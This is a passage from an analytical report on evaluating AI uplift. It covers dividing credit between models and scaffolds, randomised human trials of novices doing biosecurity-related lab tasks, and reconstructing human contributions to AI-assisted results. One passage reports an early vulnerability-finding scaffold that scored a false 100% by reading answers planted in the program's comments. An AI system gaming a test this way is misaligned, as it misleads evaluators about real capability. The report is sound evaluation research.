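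With the minimal scaffold, switching from the weak model to the strong one raises the score by 25 points, from 5% to 30%. With the full scaffold, the same switch raises it by 55 points, from 25% to 80%. Switching from the minimal scaffold to the full one adds 20 points for the weak model and 50 for the strong one.

One way to get a single figure for each is to average over the two orders in which an engineer could make the upgrades:

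- If the model comes first, it adds 25 points and the scaffold then adds 50.
- If the scaffold comes first, it adds 20 points and the model then adds 55.

The model's average is (25 + 55) / 2 = 40 points and the scaffold's is (20 + 50) / 2 = 35, which add up to the full improvement of 75 points. Economists call this average the *Shapley value*. It works for any number of components, but testers have to run every combination, and five components have 32 combinations.

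The averages add up to the total gain of 75 points, but they depend on a choice about how to divide the points that require both components. The strong model alone adds 25 points and the full scaffold alone adds 20, so the remaining 30 appear only when both are present. Averaging credits each component with half of those 30 points. The data don't support an equal split over any other, since removing either component loses all 30.

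Fortunately, an official rarely needs to divide the credit. A decision usually changes one component while the other stays as it is, and the table then gives the answer directly:

| Decision | Relevant figure |
|---|---|
| Whether to release the strong model when attackers have only minimal scaffolds | 25 points (5% to 30%) |
| Whether to release the strong model when attackers already have the full scaffold | 55 points (25% to 80%) |
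| Whether to allow publication of the full scaffold when the strong model is already on sale | 50 points (30% to 80%) |
| Whether to allow a product that combines the two | 80%, compared with what its users can do now |

A regulator can't answer any of these questions from the averages of 40 and 35. The averages are useful as a rough description of where an improvement came from, for instance in a report on progress in the field.

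Each combination also needs enough tasks. If the four sets of results are independent, 100 tasks per combination would give the 30 points of joint improvement a margin of error of about 15 points either way. With ten tasks per combination, the margin would be nearly 50 points, so the testers couldn't tell whether the model and the scaffold reinforced each other.

### An ablation with a very small model

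Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, ran an ablation on a system for finding software flaws. The model had 1.2 billion parameters, less than 1/300 as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and the whole system ran on an ordinary laptop in about four minutes. The researchers tested it on a program of about 550 lines, in which they had planted nine weaknesses and some harmless code that looked suspicious.

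The full system combined seven agents running the model with conventional tools. Software searched the code for known risky patterns, and a fuzzer tried inputs that the researchers had written by hand. Another component corrected the labels on the findings. The researchers then switched off the handcrafted parts, so the model had to identify the faulty lines or write inputs that would crash the program by itself.

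| Configuration | What counted as a find | Found, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | A weakness identified in the code or by a crash | 9 |
| Without the handcrafted parts | The model cited the faulty line | 2 |
| Without the handcrafted parts | The model's own input crashed the program | 0 |

The handwritten inputs and the pattern search accounted for seven of the nine finds in this experiment, although a journalist could truthfully report in a headline that a tiny model on a laptop had found every flaw in a program. The model received credit for only one find, a password written into the code, which a conventional search had also found. Some of the inputs that the model wrote contained placeholder text instead of data.

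Comparing nine with zero slightly overstates the difference, because the two figures use different scoring rules. A password in the code can't cause a crash, so no system could have scored nine by crashes alone. If either kind of finding counts, the scores are nine and two. The model's own score is also unstable. Riegler and colleagues report that the same setup could cite anywhere from none to four of the weaknesses in different runs.

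The researchers had also developed the scaffold over five versions against these same nine weaknesses. One early version scored a false 100% because it read the answers in the program's comments. The researchers accept that the perfect score shows little about other software, and rest their case on the gap between the two configurations. They argue that tuning the scaffold couldn't have created the gap, since it didn't help the model working alone. But it did raise the full system's score, which widened the gap, so the gap might be much smaller on a program the researchers had never seen.

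The comparison also lacks a run of the scaffold without the model, which is needed to measure how much the model adds. The model's score alone measures only what it can do unaided. In this case, the breakdown of finds suggests that the scaffold would have done about as well without the model.

The experiment used one small program and one very small model, so it can't show how much a leading model depends on its scaffold, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that a whole system can get a perfect score when the model contributes almost nothing.

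### How much scaffolds matter for stronger models

For stronger models, the evidence is mixed. Riegler and colleagues rely on AgentFlow, a 2026 system by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues that automatically searches for better scaffolds. The AgentFlow paper compared publicly ranked scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks using the same model, and success rates ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Scores differ much less among the best scaffolds. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in many scaffolds. AgentFlow's scaffold came first with 84.3%, ForgeCode scored 81.4%, and the tenth, Terminus 2, scored 65.6%. That 19-point gap is still large enough to change the order of competing models, but the fourfold range must come from scaffolds much further down the ranking, which an attacker who can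 choose a scaffold has no reason to use.

AgentFlow also searched for flaws in a widely used web browser, using a freely downloadable model. It found ten previously unknown flaws, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search used 192 specialised chips for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $65,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. This is good evidence that a well-funded group doesn't need a restricted model to find serious flaws. To find out how much the scaffold added, someone would have to run the same model on the same browser with a plain scaffold and the same budget.

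Other researchers have found that the choice of scaffold hardly matters for general programming:

- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 series of coding requests. None of three well-known scaffolds raised any model's success rate above what it achieved in a minimal one.
- The research institute imec ran two models in three scaffolds, and all six combinations solved between 28 and 33 of 64 tasks.
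- *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

These findings can be reconciled with AgentFlow's. The scaffolds in the coding studies are general-purpose products that do similar things, so swapping one for another removes very little expertise. A scaffold built for a particular kind of attack could matter much more. Officials should therefore not accept a test of three interchangeable coding products as evidence that a specialised scaffold adds nothing. The difference in token use also matters, because the scaffold that uses more tokens would use up a fixed budget sooner.

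Model upgrades have large effects too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the success rate on software repairs from 49.0% to 73.2%. Changing the scaffold around OpenAI's older GPT-4o raised that model's success rate from 23.2% to 38.8%. The survey also found that complicated scaffolds were not reliably better than simple ones, so the length of a scaffold's code is a poor guide to its effect on performance.

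A specialised scaffold needs to be tested on held-out tasks, just as a model does. *MetaVul* (2026), another automatic search for scaffolds, scores the scaffolds it selects on code samples kept out of the search, and also tests them with models that were not used in the search.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A striking recent example involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

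ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, got the lower score with its Standard harness, a minimal scaffold used for every company's models. With this harness, the model keeps only its own notes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model doesn't lose the early part of a game.

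The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so they don't isolate the scaffold. ARC Prize also published the results for each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so the two upgrades partly substitute for each other, whereas in the invented example they reinforced each other. More effort helps a great deal when the model loses its earlier reasoning, but hardly at all when it can keep it. Scores in the right-hand column also have almost no room to rise. Each ARC Prize score comes from a single run, so the small differences in that column mean very little.

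Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. TNW's later *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the two scores differed in both model and harness.

Still, the headline overstates the harness's contribution. With the Standard harness for both, Astra leads Sol by 55 points. Sol's score on the same games with the adapter is missing, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar features raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. If they also tripled its score on the non-public games that ARC Prize uses for its official results, Sol would reach about 23%. Averaging over the two orders in which the model and harness could be changed would then attribute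 roughly 66 points of the 92-point rise to the model and 26 to the harness. The 23% is only a guess, but the model would account for most of the rise unless Sol did far better with the adapter than OpenAI's test suggests.

What a scaffold supplies also matters. The handwritten inputs in the laptop experiment gave the system knowledge about software flaws that the model lacked. Preserved reasoning gives Astra no knowledge about puzzles, and OpenAI describes this feature as one of two settings that any developer can turn on. If every customer can turn it on in a minute, an official deciding about the model should treat it as part of what the model offers.

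### Should regulators assess the model or the whole system?

OpenAI argues that people who compare models should use the settings in its products, because those match real use. Its models are trained to build on their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions few customers experience. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results support OpenAI's technical point.

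Attackers and customers use whole systems, so the danger depends on the best combination of model and software they can get. In the invented example, a victim faces an attack that succeeds 80% of the time, regardless of how much the model and the scaffold each contribute. An official who looked only at the result with the minimal scaffold would see 30% and badly underestimate the threat.

A common scaffold is meant to make comparisons fair and repeatable. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model with identical code and avoids commercial scaffolds. A score from a commercial scaffold partly reflects that product's engineering, and nobody can reproduce it once the company updates the software. A common scaffold can still suit some models better than others, as the Standard harness did. *Claw-Eval* checks for this by counting how often its software rejects each model's commands.

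Both sides are right about different decisions. The best available combination is the right measure of how large a danger is, but not of how much restricting one component would reduce it. In the example, removing the strong model would lower the score of attackers with the full scaffold from 80% to 25%. If the weak model had scored 75% in that scaffold, the danger today would be the same, but restricting the strong model would achieve almost nothing.

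Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting models is necessary but not enough, and that whoever builds a scaffold should have to assess the resulting system. They point to a gap in EU law. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so a company could greatly increase what a model can do without taking on those duties. Other provisions might cover some builders, but the researchers think it is uncertain whether they apply.

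They also consider the objection that building good scaffolds takes expertise, so restricting models still stops the typical attacker. They reply that the groups policymakers worry about most, such as state-backed hackers and organised criminals, already have the expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it. This argument is persuasive for published scaffolds but weaker for private ones, which a small criminal group may be unable to build or buy. Officials therefore need to know which scaffolds are in circulation.

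The boundary between model and scaffold is also becoming less clear. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver, when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. *EVO-BENCH* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can improve their own scaffolds. Tools that a model writes during the test are part of its performance, while tools that people gave it beforehand are part of the scaffold. If a stronger model wrote the scaffold beforehand, the tested model's score includes some of the stronger model's work, and the evaluation report should disclose this.

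### Which results to request

An official making a decision about a new model should ask for test results for both that model and the best one already available, each run in a common minimal scaffold and in the strongest scaffold the relevant users could get. Every test should use the same tasks, token budgets and number of attempts. Engineers should also spend similar effort adapting the strong scaffold to each model, since a scaffold tuned only for the new model will exaggerate its lead.

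Separating a model's effect from that of its scaffold, the software around it, is practical. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for finding and repairing software flaws, already does this by running several pairings of model and scaffold, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. *Harbor-Index* ran models from three companies both in each company's own scaffold and in a common one, three times per task, to identify tasks that are still hard.

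If there is money for only one more test, testing the older model in the full scaffold is usually the best choice. Developers tend to announce the new model's score in their best scaffold, and this test shows how much of that score people could get without the new model. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes a similar comparison. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a finding scores zero when a public tool gets an equivalent result in an equivalent scaffold, without extra expert help.

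An official deciding about a product should start with the success rate of the complete system that customers will receive, compared with what those customers use now. If the rate is worryingly high, ablations can help the official choose a remedy. Removing a collection of attack inputs might solve the problem while leaving the rest of the product useful, or it might change nothing because the model can write its own. The company should repeat the main tests after a major update to the model or the scaffold.

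## Measuring the human contribution by controlled experiment

Comparing models and scaffolds doesn't measure what the user contributes. If a security specialist runs a system that finds 80% of the flaws, some of that success may be due to her, because she knew where to look or noticed that an answer was wrong and asked again. The most direct way to find out what a model adds to people's abilities is to give it to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare the results.

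### Three conditions and two subtractions

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing the same tasks under at least three conditions:

- *Human alone*: people work without the model, but with the search engines, documents and other tools they would normally have.
- *AI alone*: the model attempts the tasks by itself, in a scaffold that people built beforehand.
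- *Human with AI*: people use the model as they would outside the experiment.

Two subtractions then summarise the results:

Uplift = human with AI − human alone

Synergy = human with AI − the better of human alone and AI alone

Suppose two models each raise people's success rate on some task from 20% to 60%. The figures are invented.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Uplift | Synergy |
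|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20% | 55% | 60% | 40 points | 5 points |
| Model Q | 20% | 10% | 60% | 40 points | 40 points |

A study without the AI-alone condition would report the same 40-point uplift for both models, although they call for different responses from a regulator.

Model P achieves most of its score unaided. Its users add only 5 points, so someone with no skill, or a program that starts thousands of runs, would do nearly as well. Screening customers for dangerous expertise would therefore achieve little. But tests of the model alone are a good guide to the danger, and officials can repeat them cheaply for each new version.

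Model Q is dangerous mainly because of what people can do with it. An official who saw only the 10% result would probably clear the model, yet people who use it triple their success rate. The danger depends on how many people have the skills to work with it, so rules about who gets access could help a great deal. The official would also need to rerun the human part of the study from time to time, because people may get better at using the model even if the model doesn't change.

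Vaccaro and colleagues define both measures as ratios instead of differences, so both invented models would have a threefold uplift. Ratios make it easier to compare studies that use different scales, but they can make a tiny change look large. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold uplift but a gain of only 0.4 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model makes something new possible, but in a small study it may also be due to luck. If 20 people without the model all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Asking for the success rates themselves is safest.

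### When the model does better without its user

Synergy can be negative. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks were questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity, and the models dated from the first half of 2025. On one test, novices scored 10% with the internet alone and 41% when they also had AI models, an uplift of 31 points. The average model also scored 41% by itself, so the novices added nothing to what it could do.

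On two other tests, the models scored 49% and 61% alone, but novices who used them scored 25% and 42%, a synergy of about −24 and −18 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices relied on the models too little. If so, the measured uplift understates the danger, because the same people could have done better by copying the model's answers.

The novices with AI clearly beat the best model working alone on one test, by 28% to 21%. This may not reflect synergy, because a few participants found the full questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

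Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. They report this as "4.16× more accurate", and a later review, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, repeats the claim. But 4.16 is an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the two groups, not their accuracy. The effect is still large, but much of it comes from only ten people, who did all the written and multiple-choice tests and alternated between having AI and not having it.

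Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had what the study calls ample time. The result doesn't show that a novice with AI can replace an expert who has a week.

### Designing a fair trial

In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers choose at random which participants get the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from medicine, psychology and economics into 33 guidelines. They address five questions: whether the study measured the right ability, whether the model caused the difference, to whom the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether outsiders can check it. The guidelines are a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that nobody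 has yet tested them in practice. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check against practice because it draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such studies.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest and longest trial of its type. The trial is a good example of the choices involved. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus but used harmless materials. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

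Researchers can't recruit terrorists for these experiments, so they use stand-ins, whose motives and skills differ from those of the people a regulator worries about. Even "novice" can mean several things. Hong and colleagues accepted anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so they probably knew more than a randomly chosen member of the public.

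**The control group.** People without the model should have whatever they would realistically use instead, or the study will exaggerate the uplift. Hong and colleagues let the control group use search engines, textbooks and videos, and read online forums without posting questions. In one long task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups received the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, perhaps because finding that paper was the hard part. (The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.)

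Both studies compared AI with no AI. An official deciding about a *new* model needs a different control group, one that has the best model already available. But this comparison can miss a gradual increase, which one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the "boiling frog" problem. If each of six successive models adds 5 points to the one before, no single trial will look alarming, but the total increase will be 30 points. It makes sense to include both control groups when there is money for them.

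**Random assignment.** People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or skilled than those who don't, so comparing volunteers with everyone else can show a difference that the model didn't cause. Random assignment prevents this, as long as the groups stay separate. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician make the assignments, and the two groups worked in different rooms. Where participants are classmates or coworkers who will share what they learn, the guidelines recommend assigning whole teams instead of individuals.

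People in the control group may also cheat by using the AI. As one practitioner pointed out, a patient in a drug trial would struggle to get the experimental drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. If a fifth of model Q's control group secretly used it, that group would score 28% instead of 20%, and the measured uplift would fall from 40 points to 32. Hong and colleagues supplied restricted laptops and blocked AI sites. Four of the 76 people in their control group later admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Researchers can encourage such admissions by offering an amnesty at the end.

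Every participant in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI models before the assignment. Even so, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners may show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice. A trial with lightly trained users measures what such people can do today. A regulator who expects a model to remain available for years should also want results from well-trained users.

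Short trials are cheap and easy to supervise, but they don't reveal problems that take weeks to appear in real projects. Longer trials give participants more time to drop out, swap tips or cheat.

Speed and word count are easy to measure, but a model can improve both without helping anyone do the task. Final success is more meaningful, but if hardly anyone succeeds, it is a poor measure of the difference between the groups. Researchers can reduce this problem by also recording how far each person got. Participants will always know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect their effort. The people who judge the results don't need to know who had AI, and in the laboratory trial they weren't told.

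Developers can change a model during a study without telling anyone. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The guidelines therefore call for a fixed version. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as developers released them, including GPT-5 about six weeks into the trial. That is closer to real life, but the result describes a changing mixture of models rather than any one of them.

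### What the laboratory trial found

Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference of about one person. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

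The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rate, the trial's *power*, meaning its chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, was only 36%.

An official should conclude little from this null result, which she can see by using the likelihood ratio from the earlier discussion of demonstrations. If AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would miss the effect 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would find none at least 95% of the time. The ratio is about 0.67, so an official who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability she gives to a real effect only from 50% to about 40%.

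The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices can complete a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28% can complete it with AI, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. The same model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. This result gives reason to suspect some uplift but does not demonstrate it, especially since the researchers ran this analysis only after the planned one had proved uninformative.

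The interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and a doubling, so the trial neither shows that AI helped nor rules out an important difference. Failing to find a significant effect is easily confused with finding that there is none, and a developer with a model to sell has an incentive to prefer the second interpretation. To show that any effect is too small to matter, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, in which researchers state in advance the smallest uplift that would matter and claim reassurance only if the whole interval is below it. A fivefold uplift, their example, is well outside the interval in the laboratory trial. An official worried only about an effect that large could take some comfort from the result, at least for those models and users, but one worried about a doubling could not.

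Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. But these results come from the same people, so they aren't independent evidence. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the main obstacle was learning manual skills.

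By a standard formula, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 350 people in each group, over four times as many as they had, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That assumes the usual test, which wrongly reports an effect in 5% of trials where there isn't one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% for novel claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That limit would raise the number to about 610 in each group.

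Vaccaro and colleagues instead consider missing a dangerous model the worse error, because it can do far more harm than a false alarm. They would therefore keep the 5% limit on false alarms and raise the chance of detecting a real effect to 95%. This seems the better approach for a regulator deciding whether to look more closely at a model, because a false alarm only creates some extra work. A limit stricter than 5% makes more sense for a claim that would justify lasting restrictions, or for a developer's claim that its product makes workers more productive.

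### The pilot study at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had access to the internet, and the other five had access to both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

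On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but the attempts it describes add up to only two successes. With groups this small, one person changes a success rate by 20 percentage points.

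The researchers concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since people without AI could mostly complete it. In the larger trial, the central tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them, with or without AI. A task is most informative when few people succeed without AI but more would succeed with a useful model, and finding such a task takes many trial runs. Experts at Los Alamos also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to ask the model another question. This was sensible in a pilot study because it let people reach the later stages, but it means the success rates partly reflect expert help.

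Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should describe how AI helps or fails to help, rather than aim for statistical significance. They noticed, for example, that instructions from an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed not to have this problem, though its long answers slowed people down. Observations like these can explain why a model does or doesn't help, which a success rate can't. But an official deciding whether the uplift is large enough to justify a restriction needs an estimate of its size, and a study of ten people can't provide one.

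### Novices, experts and organised groups

Chan and colleagues describe how uplift might differ between groups of users:

- Novices working alone gain information and help with problems, but they still lack practical skills.
- People with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers.
- Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth, since they already know how to do the work.
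- Organised groups can combine what a model tells them with their members' skills and equipment.
- Insiders at a laboratory may already have access that lets them get around checks on outsiders, so safeguards in the model matter less.
- States have such strong capabilities already that their relative uplift may be small, although a small improvement to a large programme could still do great harm.

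These arguments are plausible, but no trial has compared all these groups. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience in biology changed the effect of AI on one task, but all their participants were novices.

Whether a difference or a ratio looks more alarming also depends on the group. Suppose a model raises lone novices' chance of success from 1% to 3%, and organised groups' chance from 40% to 55%. The novices' relative uplift is larger (3 times against about 1.4 times), but the groups gain 15 percentage points and the novices only 2. If 1,000 novices and 10 groups make an attempt, the model leads to about 20 more successes among the novices and one or two more among the groups. An official would then have to weigh the number of successes against how much harm each could do.

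Trials with experts are harder to arrange because their time is expensive. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to study lawyers but had to use law students instead. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study in which researchers tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 published papers. They worked faster with an AI agent and recovered better when they got stuck. But the study had only five participants, all co-authors, and without an answer key they couldn't check whether the agent made the results more accurate. Paskov and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which access to AI did not improve experienced programmers' performance.

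A test that gives experts and models the same questions doesn't measure how well experts perform with a model's help. On one set of difficult laboratory problems, according to Chan and colleagues, the best model scored 44% and specialists answering in their own fields scored 22%. Without a third condition in which specialists use the model, nobody knows whether they would have scored 60% with its help, or overruled it and scored 30%.

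### Cost, delay and ethics

Human trials are expensive. Hong and colleagues' participants attended 37 sessions on average, or roughly 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000, excluding equipment and sample testing. Studies of office work cost much less. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that testing a new model on 50 programming tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000, or perhaps $100,000 with experts. The cost is low partly because the plan would estimate how long the tasks take without AI instead of measuring it. Any error in that estimate would also make the uplift figure wrong, so the method can track a trend but can't replace a control group.

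Delay is a more serious objection. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. An eight-week trial also doesn't fit into the 30 days of early access that the American executive order allows for. Researchers can't simply rerun an old trial on a new model, because they need new participants, who will probably have more experience with AI than the last group. For most models, a full trial can therefore inform a decision to keep, tighten or lift restrictions after release, but not the decision to release.

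Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safe tasks that require similar skills. They then have to argue that success on the safe task predicts success on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking this first on pairs of harmless tasks, and suggest accepting a stand-in task if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That is a low standard, since it could leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Stand-in tasks also leave out parts of the real activity. Hong and colleagues excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their results can't show whether a novice could manage a whole project.

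Several cheaper methods can provide part of the answer:

- *Expert judgement.* Specialists read the model's answers and decide how much they would help someone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on such judgements without a control group. One of its own criteria is whether the model's instructions are as good as those of a teacher with a doctorate. Like a benchmark, this measures the model's answers and not what a novice could do with them.
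- *Forecasting from benchmarks.* Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how uplift changes with benchmark scores, so that a new model's scores would predict its uplift. The idea is attractive, but it needs many comparable trials, and few exist. The models in the laboratory trial came from a generation that beat experts on biology benchmarks, and they still had no clear effect on whether novices finished the work.
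- *Simulated participants.* AI agents can play the part of novices and reveal badly designed tasks before any person takes part. Paskov and colleagues advise against using them in place of people, whose behaviour they may not match.
- *Gradual releases.* When a company gives some customers a product earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers can compare the two groups. This is cheap and realistic, and it works well for ordinary jobs. It is of little use for rare and dangerous activities, which customers don't report.

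None of these can replace a trial, but they can help an official decide when a new one is worth paying for. One task in the laboratory trial required participants to choose the right genetic material and chemicals, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Anyone can check within a day whether a newer model gets those choices right. If it does, one obstacle that held novices back in 2025 may be gone, and the official should stop relying on the old result until somebody repeats the trial.

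## Tracing the human contribution to a single result

A controlled trial compares many people doing the same task, but a discovery or a cyberattack usually happens once, and nobody does the same work without the model for comparison. To find out how much people contributed, an official has to reconstruct the events from records, as an accident investigator would.

### Assigning each stage

It helps to split the work into eight stages, because "the AI did it" can be true of some and false of others.

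| Stage | What a person might have contributed | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Knowing which question was open, important and within reach | Notes and messages from before the first run |
| Supplying unpublished knowledge | A draft, private data or a failed attempt | Uploaded files and the full opening instructions |
| Planning | Dividing the problem into parts or naming a method | All instructions to the model, in order |
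| Executing | Writing code, calculating or doing laboratory work | Tool logs, code history and laboratory notebooks |
| Correcting | Pointing out an error or a dead end | Every message that people sent during the run |
| Selecting among outputs | Picking one answer out of many | All the outputs, including the rejected ones |
| Verifying | Establishing that the answer is right and new | Reviewers' notes and literature searches |
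| Writing up | Explaining the result and crediting earlier work | Successive drafts |

The records need time stamps, because credit depends on who had an idea first. If a researcher names a method at 2:10 and the model applies it at 2:15, the idea was hers, unless the model had already suggested it at 2:05. People's recollections are a poor substitute, partly because people have reasons to exaggerate. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, point out that AI's promoters gain from overstating what it did, and that mathematicians do too, because crediting AI brings them publicity.

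Summarising the records as a percentage, such as the share of steps or words that the model produced, can be very misleading. Suppose a problem has 20 plausible leads, only one of which is right, and following a lead takes 50 steps. A specialist tells the model which lead to follow, and the model does the rest. The model has done 50 of the 51 steps, or 98%. But if it had picked a lead at random and had time for only one, its chance of success would have been 5%.

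The importance of the specialist's choice depends on how much more time and money the team would have needed without it. If the model can follow all 20 leads overnight for $10, her choice saved little. If each lead takes a month in a laboratory, she probably decided the outcome. As in an ablation, it is useful to ask how much worse the result would have been without the contribution.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

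Feng and colleagues built Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system that attempted 700 Erdős problems. They propose rating every AI-assisted result in mathematics on two scales, an idea they took from the standard levels for self-driving cars. The first scale is for autonomy:

| Level | Who produced the core mathematics |
|---|---|
| H (primarily human) | People, with minor AI help such as literature searches or routine proofs |
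| C (collaboration) | People and AI, each in an essential way |
| A (essentially autonomous) | AI, without essential human intervention |

The second scale measures significance. Level 0 is about as hard as a student exercise, level 1 is new but too minor for a research paper, and level 2 is publishable. Level 3 is a major advance that one of the five top journals would publish, and level 4 is a once-in-a-generation landmark.

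Feng and colleagues gave an A2 to their best autonomous result, a set of formulas for "eigenweights", which are constants that arise in a branch of geometry. They gave Erdős Problem 1051 an A1 and three other Erdős problems an A0. No result in the paper scored above 2. Separate scales are useful because readers easily take "autonomous" to mean "important".

The autonomy scale has two weaknesses for a regulator. First, level H covers AI contributions that the human authors could have supplied themselves, and no record can show what people could have done. In one H2 paper, Aletheia found a better mathematical bound than any of the mathematicians who had worked on the problem, though they may well have been able to find it. Second, level H covers cases where AI gave somebody the key idea by "inspiration", even if the research might never have happened otherwise. If a model gave a weapons specialist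 the idea that made a project work, the result would still be rated H, though an official would want to know about it. The rating may still be a fair way to share credit among mathematicians.

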